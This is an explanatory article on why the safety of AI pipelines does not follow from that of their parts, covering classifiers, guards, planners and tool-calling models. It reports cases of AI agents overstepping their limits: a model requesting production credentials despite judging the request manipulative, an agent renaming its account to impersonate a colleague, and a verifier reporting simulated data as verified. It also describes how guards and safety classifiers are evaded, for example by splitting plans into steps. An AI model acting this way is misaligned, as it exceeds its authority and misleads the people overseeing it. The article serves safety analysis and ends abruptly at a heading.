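# Compositional safety in AI pipelines: intent classifiers, planners, language models and the contracts between them

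## What does it mean for the safety of an AI pipeline to compose?

An AI pipeline is an AI system made of components that pass data to one another before the system says or does anything. Customer-service assistants and many coding tools work this way. According to *SETA* (2026), which presents a method for locating faults in such systems, the design is now standard even in safety-critical fields such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. A separate team or company often supplies each component and tests it alone. Compositional safety concerns the conditions under which facts about the components, such as these test results, establish that the assembled system is safe.

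Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wrote in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property." The review *System safety engineering* (2014) calls this her basic insight, because accidents rarely come from one broken part and usually involve unintended interactions among several. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, and distinguishes it from reliability. A gun that fires whenever somebody pulls the trigger is equally reliable in a crowded mall and an empty desert, but it is safe only in the desert.

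McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that research on the most advanced models typically studies the model apart from any particular application, whereas traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked about a model alone. Their main case is misuse. For example, a phishing email reads like any other email, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. They think the argument also covers many accidents, though less strongly. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that the claim is too broad, because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Even if the reply is right, improving a model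 does not settle whether it is safe in combination with the rest of a pipeline.

### What the components do

An intent classifier assigns each incoming request one label from a fixed set. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes a support channel that sorts messages into general questions, refund requests and technical support. The label determines which instructions and tools are used to handle the message. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests that a smaller, faster model may be enough for labelling, because it is easier than deciding whether a customer deserves a refund.

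A planner, often itself a language model, turns a goal into a sequence of steps. In one arrangement that Anthropic describes, a central model divides the task at run time and assigns the parts to other models, which suits tasks whose parts can't be predicted in advance.

The language model writes the text that the customer reads, and it also writes tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run an outside function, such as a payment or a database query. It gives the function's name and the values to use, such as an order number and an amount. The model only writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out, including any payment.

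Guards are components whose only job is to allow, block or alter what another component receives or produces. OpenAI's guide lists classifiers that flag off-topic or malicious messages, filters that catch personal data in replies, and simple rules such as a limit on message length. It also recommends rating the risk of every tool, so that a risky call can pause the run or go to a person. Some actions, such as large refunds, need human oversight at least until the operator is confident in the system.

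Real products blur these roles, and one model often both plans and writes the calls. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole chain to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A user's sentence becomes a plan, the plan becomes tool calls, and the tool calls become operations on a computer. Much depends on this translation. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced 917 kinds of model output through 40 popular open-source agent systems and found that 48% of them can steer what the program does next or run as code. Nearly three quarters of those never reach a person.

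### Two refunds of 150 euros

For example, an online shop might have a refund assistant with four layers, where a layer is a component viewed as a stage with inputs and outputs. An intent classifier labels the message, a planner lists the steps, a language model fills in the payment call, and a payment service executes it. The shop must not refund more than 200 euros on an order without human approval. To enforce this rule, the payment service rejects any call for more than 200 euros, and the request goes to a member of staff.

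A customer writes that both lamps in a 300-euro order arrived broken. Each lamp cost 150 euros. The layers do the following.

| Layer | What its test asks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier | Does the label fit the message? | "Refund", correctly |
| Planner | Do the steps follow the refund procedure? | One refund step for each broken lamp |
| Language model | Do the order number and amount match the plan? | Yes, in both calls |
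| Payment service | Is the call for at most 200 euros? | 150 euros, twice |

The customer receives 300 euros, and no member of staff has looked at the case. Nobody attacked the pipeline, and every component passed its makers' test.

The shop's rule is a system-level property, meaning a safety requirement on the behaviour of the whole pipeline rather than one component. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the amounts of the unapproved refunds on one order. The payment service ensures that every *x*ᵢ ≤ 200, but the shop wants *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≤ 200. Checking each call guarantees this only if there is at most one call; with *n* calls, the total can reach 200*n* euros without any check failing. The limit also has to hold across traces, where a trace is the ordered record of what the system did in one run. A customer can ask about the first lamp on Monday and the second on Friday, in two conversations with two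 traces, and the sum has to cover both.

More detailed instructions would not obviously help. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the work of other AI systems, uses a refund agent with eight written rules. Among other things, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility before moving money, and refund exactly the authorised amount. If the eligibility check works item by item, the agent can obey all eight rules in the run with the two lamps.

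The shop needs a rule about history. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that a refund policy "depends on both the current call and earlier actions". *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives a small example. A customer who had paid with a gift card asked for a refund to a credit card, but the policy there allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A general check let the call through because the credit card was a valid payment method on the customer's profile. Only a rule that used the order's payment history caught the violation.

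*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with real models that resembles the lamp example. The researchers asked each of six models ten times for an immediate refund of 1,200 dollars, under a role with a limit of 500 dollars per call. The correct response was to refund nothing and pass the request to a human. No refund above 500 dollars went through in any of the 60 trials, but in nine of them the model issued a partial refund of 500 dollars that the customer had not agreed to, which satisfied the limit but broke the procedure. Stettler and colleagues say that preventing this would require a further rule about the state of the approval. The test illustrates quite well how a per-call limit can hold while the workflow around it fails. It is weaker evidence that the limit itself works, because the company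 behind the product ran the test on a simulated authorisation layer, and only one attempt above 500 dollars ever reached the check.

### Assumptions, guarantees and contracts

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and chips from other firms' parts have a vocabulary for this, which *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) sets out at book length. An assumption is a condition that a layer's inputs and surroundings must meet for its guarantee to hold. A guarantee is a statement about the layer's output that is true whenever the assumptions are. A contract is a layer's assumptions and guarantees, written precisely enough for somebody to check.

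Xiao and colleagues, who carry the idea over to AI agents, state the formal condition. If *M* is the set of behaviours a component can show, *A* the set that its assumptions allow and *G* the set that its guarantee allows, the component satisfies the contract when

*M* ⊆ *G* ∪ *Ā*,

where *Ā* is everything outside *A*. In words: each behaviour either meets the guarantee or happens in a situation that the assumptions exclude. A layer whose assumption fails has therefore not broken its contract, whatever it goes on to do. In their example, an agent guarantees that it issues refunds only within the authorised limit, on the assumption that a separate policy service supplies valid authorisation information. With wrong information, the agent can overpay and still have kept its contract.

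The shop's payment service guarantees that each refund it executes is at most 200 euros, regardless of what the other components do. The shop has been treating this as a guarantee that refunds on each *order* total at most 200 euros. The service can guarantee that only if it receives at most one refund call per order.

Discharging an assumption means showing that it follows from the guarantees of other layers. *Contract-Based Reasoning for Component Systems with Complex Interactions* (Quinton, Graf and Passerone, 2010) also allows the use of what is known about the world outside the system. For the shop, the planner would have to guarantee at most one refund step per order, across all conversations, and the language model would have to guarantee one call per step. There would also have to be no other route to the payment service, such as software that resends a call when the network is slow.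 Nobody tested the planner for anything like this. Its test checked whether the steps were sensible, and a plan with two refunds for two broken lamps would pass.

Quinton and colleagues also warn against discharging assumptions in a circle. They construct two components that each rely on the other to forbid a certain action, and that together permit it. The shop could easily make this mistake if its planner relied on the payment service to enforce all limits, while the payment service relied on the planner to limit the number of calls.

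The safety of a pipeline composes when one can derive the system-level property from the stated properties of the parts and the way they are connected. Any component can then be replaced by another that satisfies the same contract, and the derivation still holds. The shop could make its pipeline's safety compose by having the payment service add up earlier refunds on the order before it pays, so that the number of calls no longer matters.

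A pipeline's safety depends partly on how its components are connected. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the documentation for its agent-building software, input guards run only for the first agent in a chain and output guards only for the agent that produces the final answer. Even a flawless input guard therefore does not check what a second agent receives. OpenAI advises developers who need a check around every tool call to put it next to the tool that has the side effect.

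When safety does not compose, a pipeline may still be safe, perhaps for reasons nobody has written down, but its safety cannot be inferred from the safety of its parts. The only evidence is then a test of the whole pipeline, which covers only the version and conditions tested. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that the inference from parts to whole can fail even for two agents that are each incapable of reaching a forbidden capability. Qu and colleagues see a more basic gap in AI agents. They argue that developers mostly add defences without having said what property the defences are supposed to secure. Compiler engineers, by contrast, have an agreed definition of a correct translation, and there is a proof that one realistic C compiler meets it.

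### False assumptions and unstated ones

An assumption can cause problems for the shop if it is false or if nobody has stated it, and the two cases need different remedies. Suppose the payment service's documentation states that callers send at most one refund call per order, but the planner sends two. Because the false assumption is written down, somebody can find the mismatch by comparing the documentation with the planner's output, and ordinary software can refuse the second call. Xiao and colleagues built software that reports whether an assumption or a guarantee failed, which gives the operator an idea of where to look.

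Now suppose that the documentation doesn't cover this, and that the planner could only refund whole orders when the shop launched the assistant. A refund for a 300-euro order then led to a single call for 300 euros, which the payment service rejected, and a member of staff took over. The shop's rule held in every case, but only because of a true assumption that nobody had stated. Some months later, the planner's developers add refunds for single items, so that a customer with one broken lamp need not send back both. The change is a reasonable improvement, and the planner passes its tests. Nobody has a reason to retest the payment service, because it hasn't changed. But the rule now fails for a customer with two broken lamps.

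Missing checks are hard to find by reading the code because, as Weng and colleagues point out, they leave no trace there. They therefore had one AI agent derive the constraints that each model call needs from a description of its purpose, without access to the code, while another agent extracted the constraints that the code implements. Human reviewers checked both. Of the 496 places where a program calls a model, 82% had checks before and after the call, yet 63% of the needed constraints were unmet and only 5.3% of the places satisfied their whole contract. A less demanding list of needed constraints would lower the 63% figure. It is harder to explain away the finding that most developers had written checks but seldom the full set that the call required.

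Stating assumptions explicitly lets engineers trace the effects of a later change. In the scheme of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), if a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can find every contract whose proof uses the changed condition. The shop's developers had no list of assumptions when they added refunds for single items, so one of them would have had to guess that a new kind of step in the planner affected a spending limit in the payment service.

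## What do classifiers, planners and language models each take for granted?

The shop's missing list of assumptions would have to cover more than the number of refund calls per order. Each layer depends on several facts about its input, and its own test often holds those facts fixed. For example, an intent classifier's test set may contain only messages that fit one of its labels, so the test can't show how the classifier handles other messages. Researchers have measured how often many of these assumptions fail, but mostly for one layer at a time and on systems simpler than real products.

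### Intent classifiers

A standard intent classifier computes a probability for every label and outputs the label with the highest one. For a message *u* and a set of labels *Y*, the output is

*ŷ* = arg max *P*(*y* | *u*), with *y* ranging over *Y*.

A classifier with a fixed set of labels always outputs one of them, even when none fits. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp gave her an electric shock, and the shop's labels are "refund", "delivery" and "product question". The classifier might output "refund", and the planner would have no sign that the message was a safety report.

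Engineers call such requests out of scope. They can be about anything, as Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, so no training set can cover them all. The team added a second stage to the classifier in a commercial dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. Software measures how much each message differs from the training data, and a language model reviews the unusual ones, choosing one of the classifier's three most likely labels or "out of scope".

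When this model reviewed every message, it recognised 40% of the out-of-scope requests before fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and 70% afterwards. In both versions, about half of the messages it flagged as out of scope were in scope. Even after fine-tuning, this purpose-built check would have let 30% of out-of-scope requests reach the next layer with an ordinary label.

Larger models are better at recognising out-of-scope requests. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compares classifiers on a public test set, where Claude recognised 85.6% of these requests and RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that developers fine-tune for such tasks, recognised 58.1%. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary requests, so a shop that tested only those would see no reason to pay for the larger model.

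Catching more out-of-scope requests can also make the classifier worse at labelling in-scope ones. On messages from a gaming company's chatbot, about 68% of which were out of scope, one earlier method caught 95% of the out-of-scope messages but labelled only 41% of the in-scope ones correctly. Zaera and colleagues' method caught 75% and labelled 56% correctly. The better choice depends on what the later layers do with a wrong label and how much an unnecessary handover to staff costs, neither of which is measured by the classifier's own test.

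A classifier also relies on live messages resembling its training data, and on the labels staying the same. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* reports that RoBERTa scored 96.8% on the application it was trained for and 0% on another, because it cannot output a label it wasn't trained on. A language model that received the right list of labels with each message scored about 94% on both. If the shop adds a label for exchanges, a classifier like RoBERTa will keep sorting those requests under the old labels until someone retrains it.

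### Guards

Many guards are language models that read a chat message or a reply and classify it as safe or unsafe. Such a guard relies on the text containing everything needed to classify it correctly. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives two cases with the same user request, tool call and successful delivery. Only one is a violation, because different policies apply. According to *BraveGuard* (2026), the safety of an action can also depend on which files an agent opened earlier or what it sends over the network later. The shop's second refund of 150 euros is one such action.

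Guards can also overlook a missing step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that existing guard models mostly look for forbidden actions, such as sending a secret key to an outside service. If the refund agent pays without first verifying the customer, the violation is the skipped verification, and every action in the trace may still be permitted.

A guard that judges single actions fairly well may do little to make the whole task safe. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guards for agents that operate a desktop computer. The best guard classified 79.9% of 324 individual actions correctly. An agent then attempted 45 ordinary tasks in environments where a convenient shortcut would do damage, for instance by overwriting files. It completed 17 tasks (37.8%) unsafely without a guard and 15 (33.3%) with the best guard. That difference could easily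 be chance, and the number of tasks completed safely did not change. The guards probably helped so little partly because they were much less accurate on actions from these riskier environments than on the other actions in the test.

The format of the input also matters. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested several public guards on ATBench, a collection of long agent traces. It scored them out of 100 by F1, which combines the share of unsafe traces a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

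| Guard | Designed for | F1 on agent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Chat messages and replies | 7.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Chat messages and replies | 9.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | Chat messages and replies | 8.3 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | Violations of a stated policy | 7.1 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent traces | 71.1 |

A score below 10 means a guard misses more than nine in ten unsafe traces, or more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Yet the smaller Qwen3Guard scores between 66 and 86 on chat benchmarks, so an operator who saw only those results would have no warning. The guards' confidence scores, which can determine whether a case goes to a person, were also unreliable. Every public guard in the test had at least one unfamiliar format on which its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average.

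Pham and colleagues then trained the smaller Qwen3Guard further on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several forms, including chats and agent traces. Its score on ATBench rose to 66.4, and its scores on the chat benchmarks barely fell. The training format therefore seems to matter more than model size, although the synthetic agent traces may be tidier than real ones.

A trace can also be presented to a guard built for chat in more than one way. *RePolicy* (2026) put the whole trace into one user message for Llama Guard 4, but for one version of Qwen3Guard it presented everything the agent had done as the assistant's reply. Some of the low scores in such comparisons may come from the format. An operator who connects a chat guard to an agent has to make the same choice, usually without a test that shows which format works.

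### Where and when the guards run

Even an accurate guard covers only what passes through it. OpenAI's input and output guards cover only the two ends of a chain of agents. Pydantic, which publishes another agent framework, documents a similar arrangement, in which an input guard first runs on the initial request to the model and an output guard runs on the final output.

Everything in between needs separate checks, including plans, tool calls, tool results and messages between agents. If a customer uploads an invoice and a tool extracts its text, that text can enter the model's context without passing the input guard. OpenAI offers guards for individual tools, but they run only on the tools a developer has attached them to. If a team adds a second payment tool and forgets to attach the guard, that tool can make payments without being checked.

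A guard that runs in the right place can still finish too late. The JavaScript version of OpenAI's software starts input guards alongside the model and its tool calls by default. A developer can make the agent wait for the guard's verdict, which OpenAI recommends when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky. With the default setting, a slow guard could reject a message after a payment call has gone out. The rejection would stop the run but wouldn't reverse the payment. The default is reasonable for an assistant that only writes text, but anyone who later gives that assistant a payment tool has to remember to change the setting.

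Operators also tend to assume that a guard judges the same text the pipeline acts on. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a study of six models with access to tools, found counterexamples in runs of GPT-5.2. The model's written answers had placeholders in place of personal data, but its tool-call arguments contained the real values, such as social security numbers. A filter that scans replies for personal data would have passed these answers.

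Finally, a guard that blocks something relies on the rest of the pipeline to handle the block. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in a public collection of failed agent runs. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the central agent, which ended that agent's work. In 25 of the 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Because the collection contains only failed runs, the proportion can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The finding itself is solid, because anyone can repeat the simple text search that produced it. The people who labelled the collection attributed 21 of these failures to an agent other than the central one.

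### Planners

A planner relies on the output of earlier layers. In the shop, it receives a label and a message, and it is tested on whether its steps suit the label. If the label is wrong, the planner can therefore pass its test with a plan for the wrong task.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) gives an early measurement of how such errors pass through a chain of three language models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the task with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Most failures that remained at the end began with the planner, whose error rate ranged from under 1% to 40% depending on the model and the test. The executor and critic seldom repaired its errors, and the highest repair rate for any model in either role was 10%.

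These numbers are a weak guide to real planning. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, and the "plan" was a first answer. Barrak attributes a failure to the planner whenever all three stages were wrong, so a question that was too hard for every model counts against the planner. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also old. The result on handoffs between stages is more useful. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61% to 98% when the software validated each stage's output and passed it on in a fixed format. Most other combinations gained less, and a few lost up to two points.

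More recently, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and identified the earliest fault that contributed to each failure. Half of these faults occurred within the first 18% of the run, and the visible symptom typically appeared after a further two thirds of the run. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted description of the task. This was much like passing on a wrong label, because the agents that did the work never received the real question.

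In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, a verifying agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the system changed its next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form. Going back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault was in the plan or the task description and a restart would have repeated it.

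The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often similar systems notice an error and recover. A language model annotated the runs, and no human has yet spot-checked its labels. It placed the error's origin within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that could be compared. The tasks were question answering and programming, and hardly any run changed an outside system, so it is still unclear how far errors travel when a pipeline can issue payments.

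Planners also rely on tools' status reports and descriptions. Wang and colleagues found agents that passed a placeholder to a tool, such as dummy text in place of an access key, after which the tool reported success. A planner that accepts this report will continue as if the step had worked. Tool descriptions may also be deliberately false. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) cites earlier work on attacks in which an adversary supplies malicious tools.

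An accurate tool description may still omit information that a planner needs. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that the usual format has fields for a tool's name, purpose and parameters, but none for whether an action can be undone or what authorisation it requires. The description given to the shop's planner can therefore include the refund tool's parameters, an order number and an amount, but may omit that the 200-euro limit applies to each call separately.

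The most harmful assumption is probably that some other component has checked permission. Wang and colleagues describe a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The chat software allowed the renaming because administrators may rename accounts, but no component was responsible for checking whether the task gave the agent any reason to do so.

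The same assumption appears in the written reasoning from a run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Cartagena and Teixeira quote. The model identified a request as manipulative and wrote that it would not go along with it, but then used its tools anyway to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It requested four production credentials, including a database password. An enforcement layer blocked the requests, but the same calls would have succeeded in the study's runs without one.

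By a rough keyword count, Claude acknowledged the risk in its reasoning before going ahead in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs. The exact figure deserves little weight because the count's error rate is unknown. Leaving permission checks to the access controls is sensible if the controls actually perform them. The danger is the circular reliance that Quinton and colleagues describe, in which the model relies on the access controls while the people who configure them assume that the model will refuse manipulative requests.

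### Language models

Developers have mostly trained and tested models on refusing harmful requests in their text replies. A pipeline that gives such a model tools relies on the model also refusing to make harmful tool calls.

*Mind the GAP* tests this in six regulated fields, including finance and law. Cartagena and Teixeira gave each model tools for reaching sensitive data and requests it should have refused. They used fixed rules to detect forbidden calls and a search for typical phrases to detect refusals in the final text. Across 17,420 runs, including some with legitimate requests for comparison, all six models sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. Under one version of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), which required the model to verify authorisation before every call, 219 such cases remained, or about 5% of the harmful requests.

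The results depended heavily on the system prompt. When it encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Under a neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, while the other models made none in only 21% to 33%. Claude's advantage came mainly from using tools less, since it made no call of any kind in 74% of those runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

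Two limits of the study affect how to read the 219 cases. The tools were mock-ups that returned all their data whatever the query, so the rules counted almost any access as forbidden, whereas a real database might have returned only the permitted records. The calls also came before the final text, so a model may have fetched the records, identified them as sensitive and then refused to repeat them, which is a milder failure than falsely reporting what it did. A later refusal makes no difference to a payment such as a refund, because the customer still has the money.

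Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared each model's answer to a request in plain chat with its behaviour on a matched request when it had tools. They used 2,304 prompts and five open models. If *R* is the set of harmful requests that a model refuses in chat, their measure is

|{*r* ∈ *R* : the model makes an unsafe call on the matched request}| / |*R*|.

Because only refused requests count, a model cannot get a high or low score merely by refusing often or seldom.

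| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call on the refused ones | Same, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls on more than twice as many of the refused requests. Command R's figure is low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

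The prompts with tools also named the tools explicitly, so the wording might account for the change. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) helps separate the effect of the wording from that of the tools, and both seem to contribute. Showing a model a tool's machine-readable description was enough to reduce refusals substantially in all eight models tested, and an explicit instruction to call the tool reduced them further.

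Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They looked for a pattern that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and that earlier research had linked to refusal. The pattern was weaker when tools were present in four of the five models, and a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring it to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases the model made no call. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The pattern seems to influence whether a model acts much more than whether its action is safe, so strengthening it would be a crude remedy. The experiment stopped at the first call without executing it, so it doesn't show what would have happened next.

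Refusal training carries over to tool calls to some extent. Nawal and colleagues asked seven small open models to fetch a web page and use it for a harmful task. The models also wrote a refusal with 34% of their calls. But further training on plain-text refusals reduced harmful calls in some models that still used tools normally. Three closed models called the tool on 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of harmless ones, so they distinguished between the two.

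Counting only tool calls would have ranked Mistral-7B as the safest of the seven models in the study. It fetched the page for just 8% of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer to 67% of them, mostly from what it had learned in training.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested a somewhat newer set of four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 scenarios each. In these 1,600 runs without a guard, it found only one case of a model refusing in words while making the unsafe call. The paper suggests that newer models may have improved, or that its scenarios and stricter definition explain the difference. Improvement can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested GPT-5.2, which in *Mind the GAP* combined a refusal with a forbidden call in 21% of the harmful requests under a neutral prompt. The definition probably matters a good deal, since *RAIL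 Guard* required the refusal and the call to come together, whereas *Mind the GAP* scored the text that the model wrote after its calls.

The models made unsafe calls without any refusal much more often, in 10.6% of the runs. GPT-5.3 did so in 16.8% of its runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.0%, although GPT-5.3 had done better in the same researchers' test of written answers.

Verma and colleagues also tried a guard that reads only the model's text and blocks the tool call if that text is unacceptable. It reduced Claude's rate from 8.0% to 2.4%, but GPT-5.2's only from 8.0% to 7.2%. An operator who replaces the model but keeps the guard could therefore lose most of the guard's benefit. The researchers work for a company that develops such guards, but this result does little to promote them.

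*AURA-Eval* (2026) confirms that stronger models still act unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions among the 20 models tested, at 16.9%. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of the scenarios that offered a safe way to fulfil the request, and in 27% to 40% of those that offered none. A test in which every request can be fulfilled safely would therefore make a model look much safer than it is. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date.

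### Who could check each assumption

Often the person who could check an assumption does not work on the layer that relies on it.

| Layer | Assumption | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier | Every request fits one of the labels | The classifier's developers, by adding out-of-scope messages to the test set |
| Intent classifier | Live messages resemble the training data | The operator, by having people label a regular sample of live messages |
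| Guard | One message or action gives enough context | The guard's supplier, by testing on whole traces, including traces with a required step missing |
| Guard | The input has the format used in training | The operator, by testing the guard on traces from its own pipeline |
| Guard | The text it judges is what the pipeline acts on | The pipeline's developers, by placing a check next to each tool |
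| Guard | Nothing irreversible happens before its verdict | The pipeline's developers, by making the agent wait for the guard |
| Guard | The rest of the pipeline handles a block safely | The pipeline's developers, by triggering a block at every stage in a test |
| Planner | The label or task description matches the request | A separate component that compares it with the user's original message |
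| Planner | Tool descriptions and success reports are true | The tool's supplier for the description; software that inspects the actual result for the report |
| Planner | Another component checks permission | The owner of the access controls, by stating which checks they perform |
| Language model | Refusal learned in text also governs tool calls | The model's supplier, by scoring calls as well as text; the operator, by repeating the test with its own tools and system prompt |

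## Can layers that each pass their own checks form an unsafe whole?

The pipeline could still be unsafe even if the right person carried out every check in that table and every layer passed. A short proof shows that two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A simulation shows how one control can alter an action after another control has approved it. In a fatal road accident in 2018, several layers worked as their designers intended but relied on things that other layers did not supply.

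### Permissions that are harmless separately

Suppose the shop's refund assistant can read customers' addresses, and a marketing agent can publish text on the shop's website. Neither can expose an address on its own, because the assistant can't publish and the marketing agent has no addresses. But if the shop lets the two agents exchange messages, the assistant can send an address to the marketing agent, which can then publish it.

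*Safety is Non-Compositional* proves its main theorem with just three capabilities, which fit this example. Let *u*₁ be reading addresses, *u*₂ publishing text and *f* exposing an address, which the shop forbids. Capabilities combine by rules of the form *S* → *T*, which means that a system with every capability in the set *S* also has every capability in *T*. Here there is a single rule:

{*u*₁, *u*₂} → {*f*}.

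The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that a system can reach from *A*. To compute it, one starts with *A*, adds *T* for every rule whose *S* is already present, and repeats this until nothing new appears. *A* is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. For the two agents,

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁},

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂},

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

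Each agent passes the check and the pair fails it, which completes the proof.

A system may also reach a forbidden capability only after several steps. In the paper's example, a travel-booking system starts with two capabilities, interpreting the request and looking up the customer's profile. Five rounds of rules give it ten more. The last, a discounted package, becomes available only once the system can book a flight, a hotel and insurance. Someone who reviewed only the two starting capabilities would probably not have predicted it.

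The failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule has only one, each reachable capability traces back through a chain of rules to one starting capability, which belongs to one agent or the other. Then

cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*),

and it is enough to check the agents separately.

Steps with several conditions are common when language models use tools. The paper finds at least one such joint dependency in 42.6% of 900 recorded traces from two public test collections (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). These are mostly ordinary dependencies, such as a price comparison that needs both a flight search and a hotel search, and nobody counted how many led to harm. In the first collection, the author's own automatic rule identified the dependencies. Two people who labelled a sample by hand largely agreed with each other, but that doesn't establish how accurate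 the rule is. The figure therefore shows that the precondition for the failure is common, but it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs.

The paper's proof covers only one kind of component check, a check of whether an agent can reach *f* alone. It therefore doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that no architecture that validates its components individually can have a formal guarantee of safety, however careful the design. A stricter check could require that the refund assistant never pass an address to another agent, which would make the pair safe. Checking the joint set also catches the problem immediately, and the paper gives an algorithm for this that runs in time proportional to the size of the rule list.

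The author also acknowledges that the underlying fact is old. Logicians have long known that two sets of statements can together imply something that neither implies alone, and security researchers have studied for decades how people gain forbidden access by combining permissions. The author works for a company, Minerva CQ, and the paper mentions a provisional patent on its method. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the proposed remedy, but hardly about the proof, which readers can quickly check.

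Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One is that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the three-capability example, however, *u*₂ adds only itself to the empty set but adds both itself and *f* to {*u*₁}. The other is that it is computationally intractable to determine whether an unsafe set would become safe if it lost any one of its capabilities. But anyone who wants to check a suspected combination can do so quickly by computing the closure of the set and of each subset with one capability removed.

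Writing the list of rules is harder. Somebody has to realise that an agent able to read addresses and publish text can expose addresses. A pipeline with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples to check, and whether a combination is harmful will often depend on what the data is about. The model also does not represent amounts. Two agents that can each refund up to 200 euros have the same set of capabilities as one such agent, so the closure would not reveal the shop's double refund.

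Unsafe combinations can also arise within a single plan. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues) reports an adversarial test in which a language model divided each of 14 business requests into three steps. Every step passed all the safety classifiers, yet 10 of the 14 plans broke company policy, for example by sending customer data outside the company without the required approval. The share of plans that broke policy fell from 71% to 36% with a weaker planner, which suggests that improving one layer can make the whole less safe. The sample is small and the requests were meant to provoke violations, so the test does not show how often ordinary requests lead to such plans.

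The same researchers propose using a language model to judge the plan as a whole, supplemented by rules about where data may flow, and report that this detected all 10 violations. That result is circular, because a plan counted as a confirmed violation only if the model had judged it unsafe. The model also raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans, which is better evidence but a very small sample. Judging the whole plan is still a sensible idea.

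### Controls that change what others have approved

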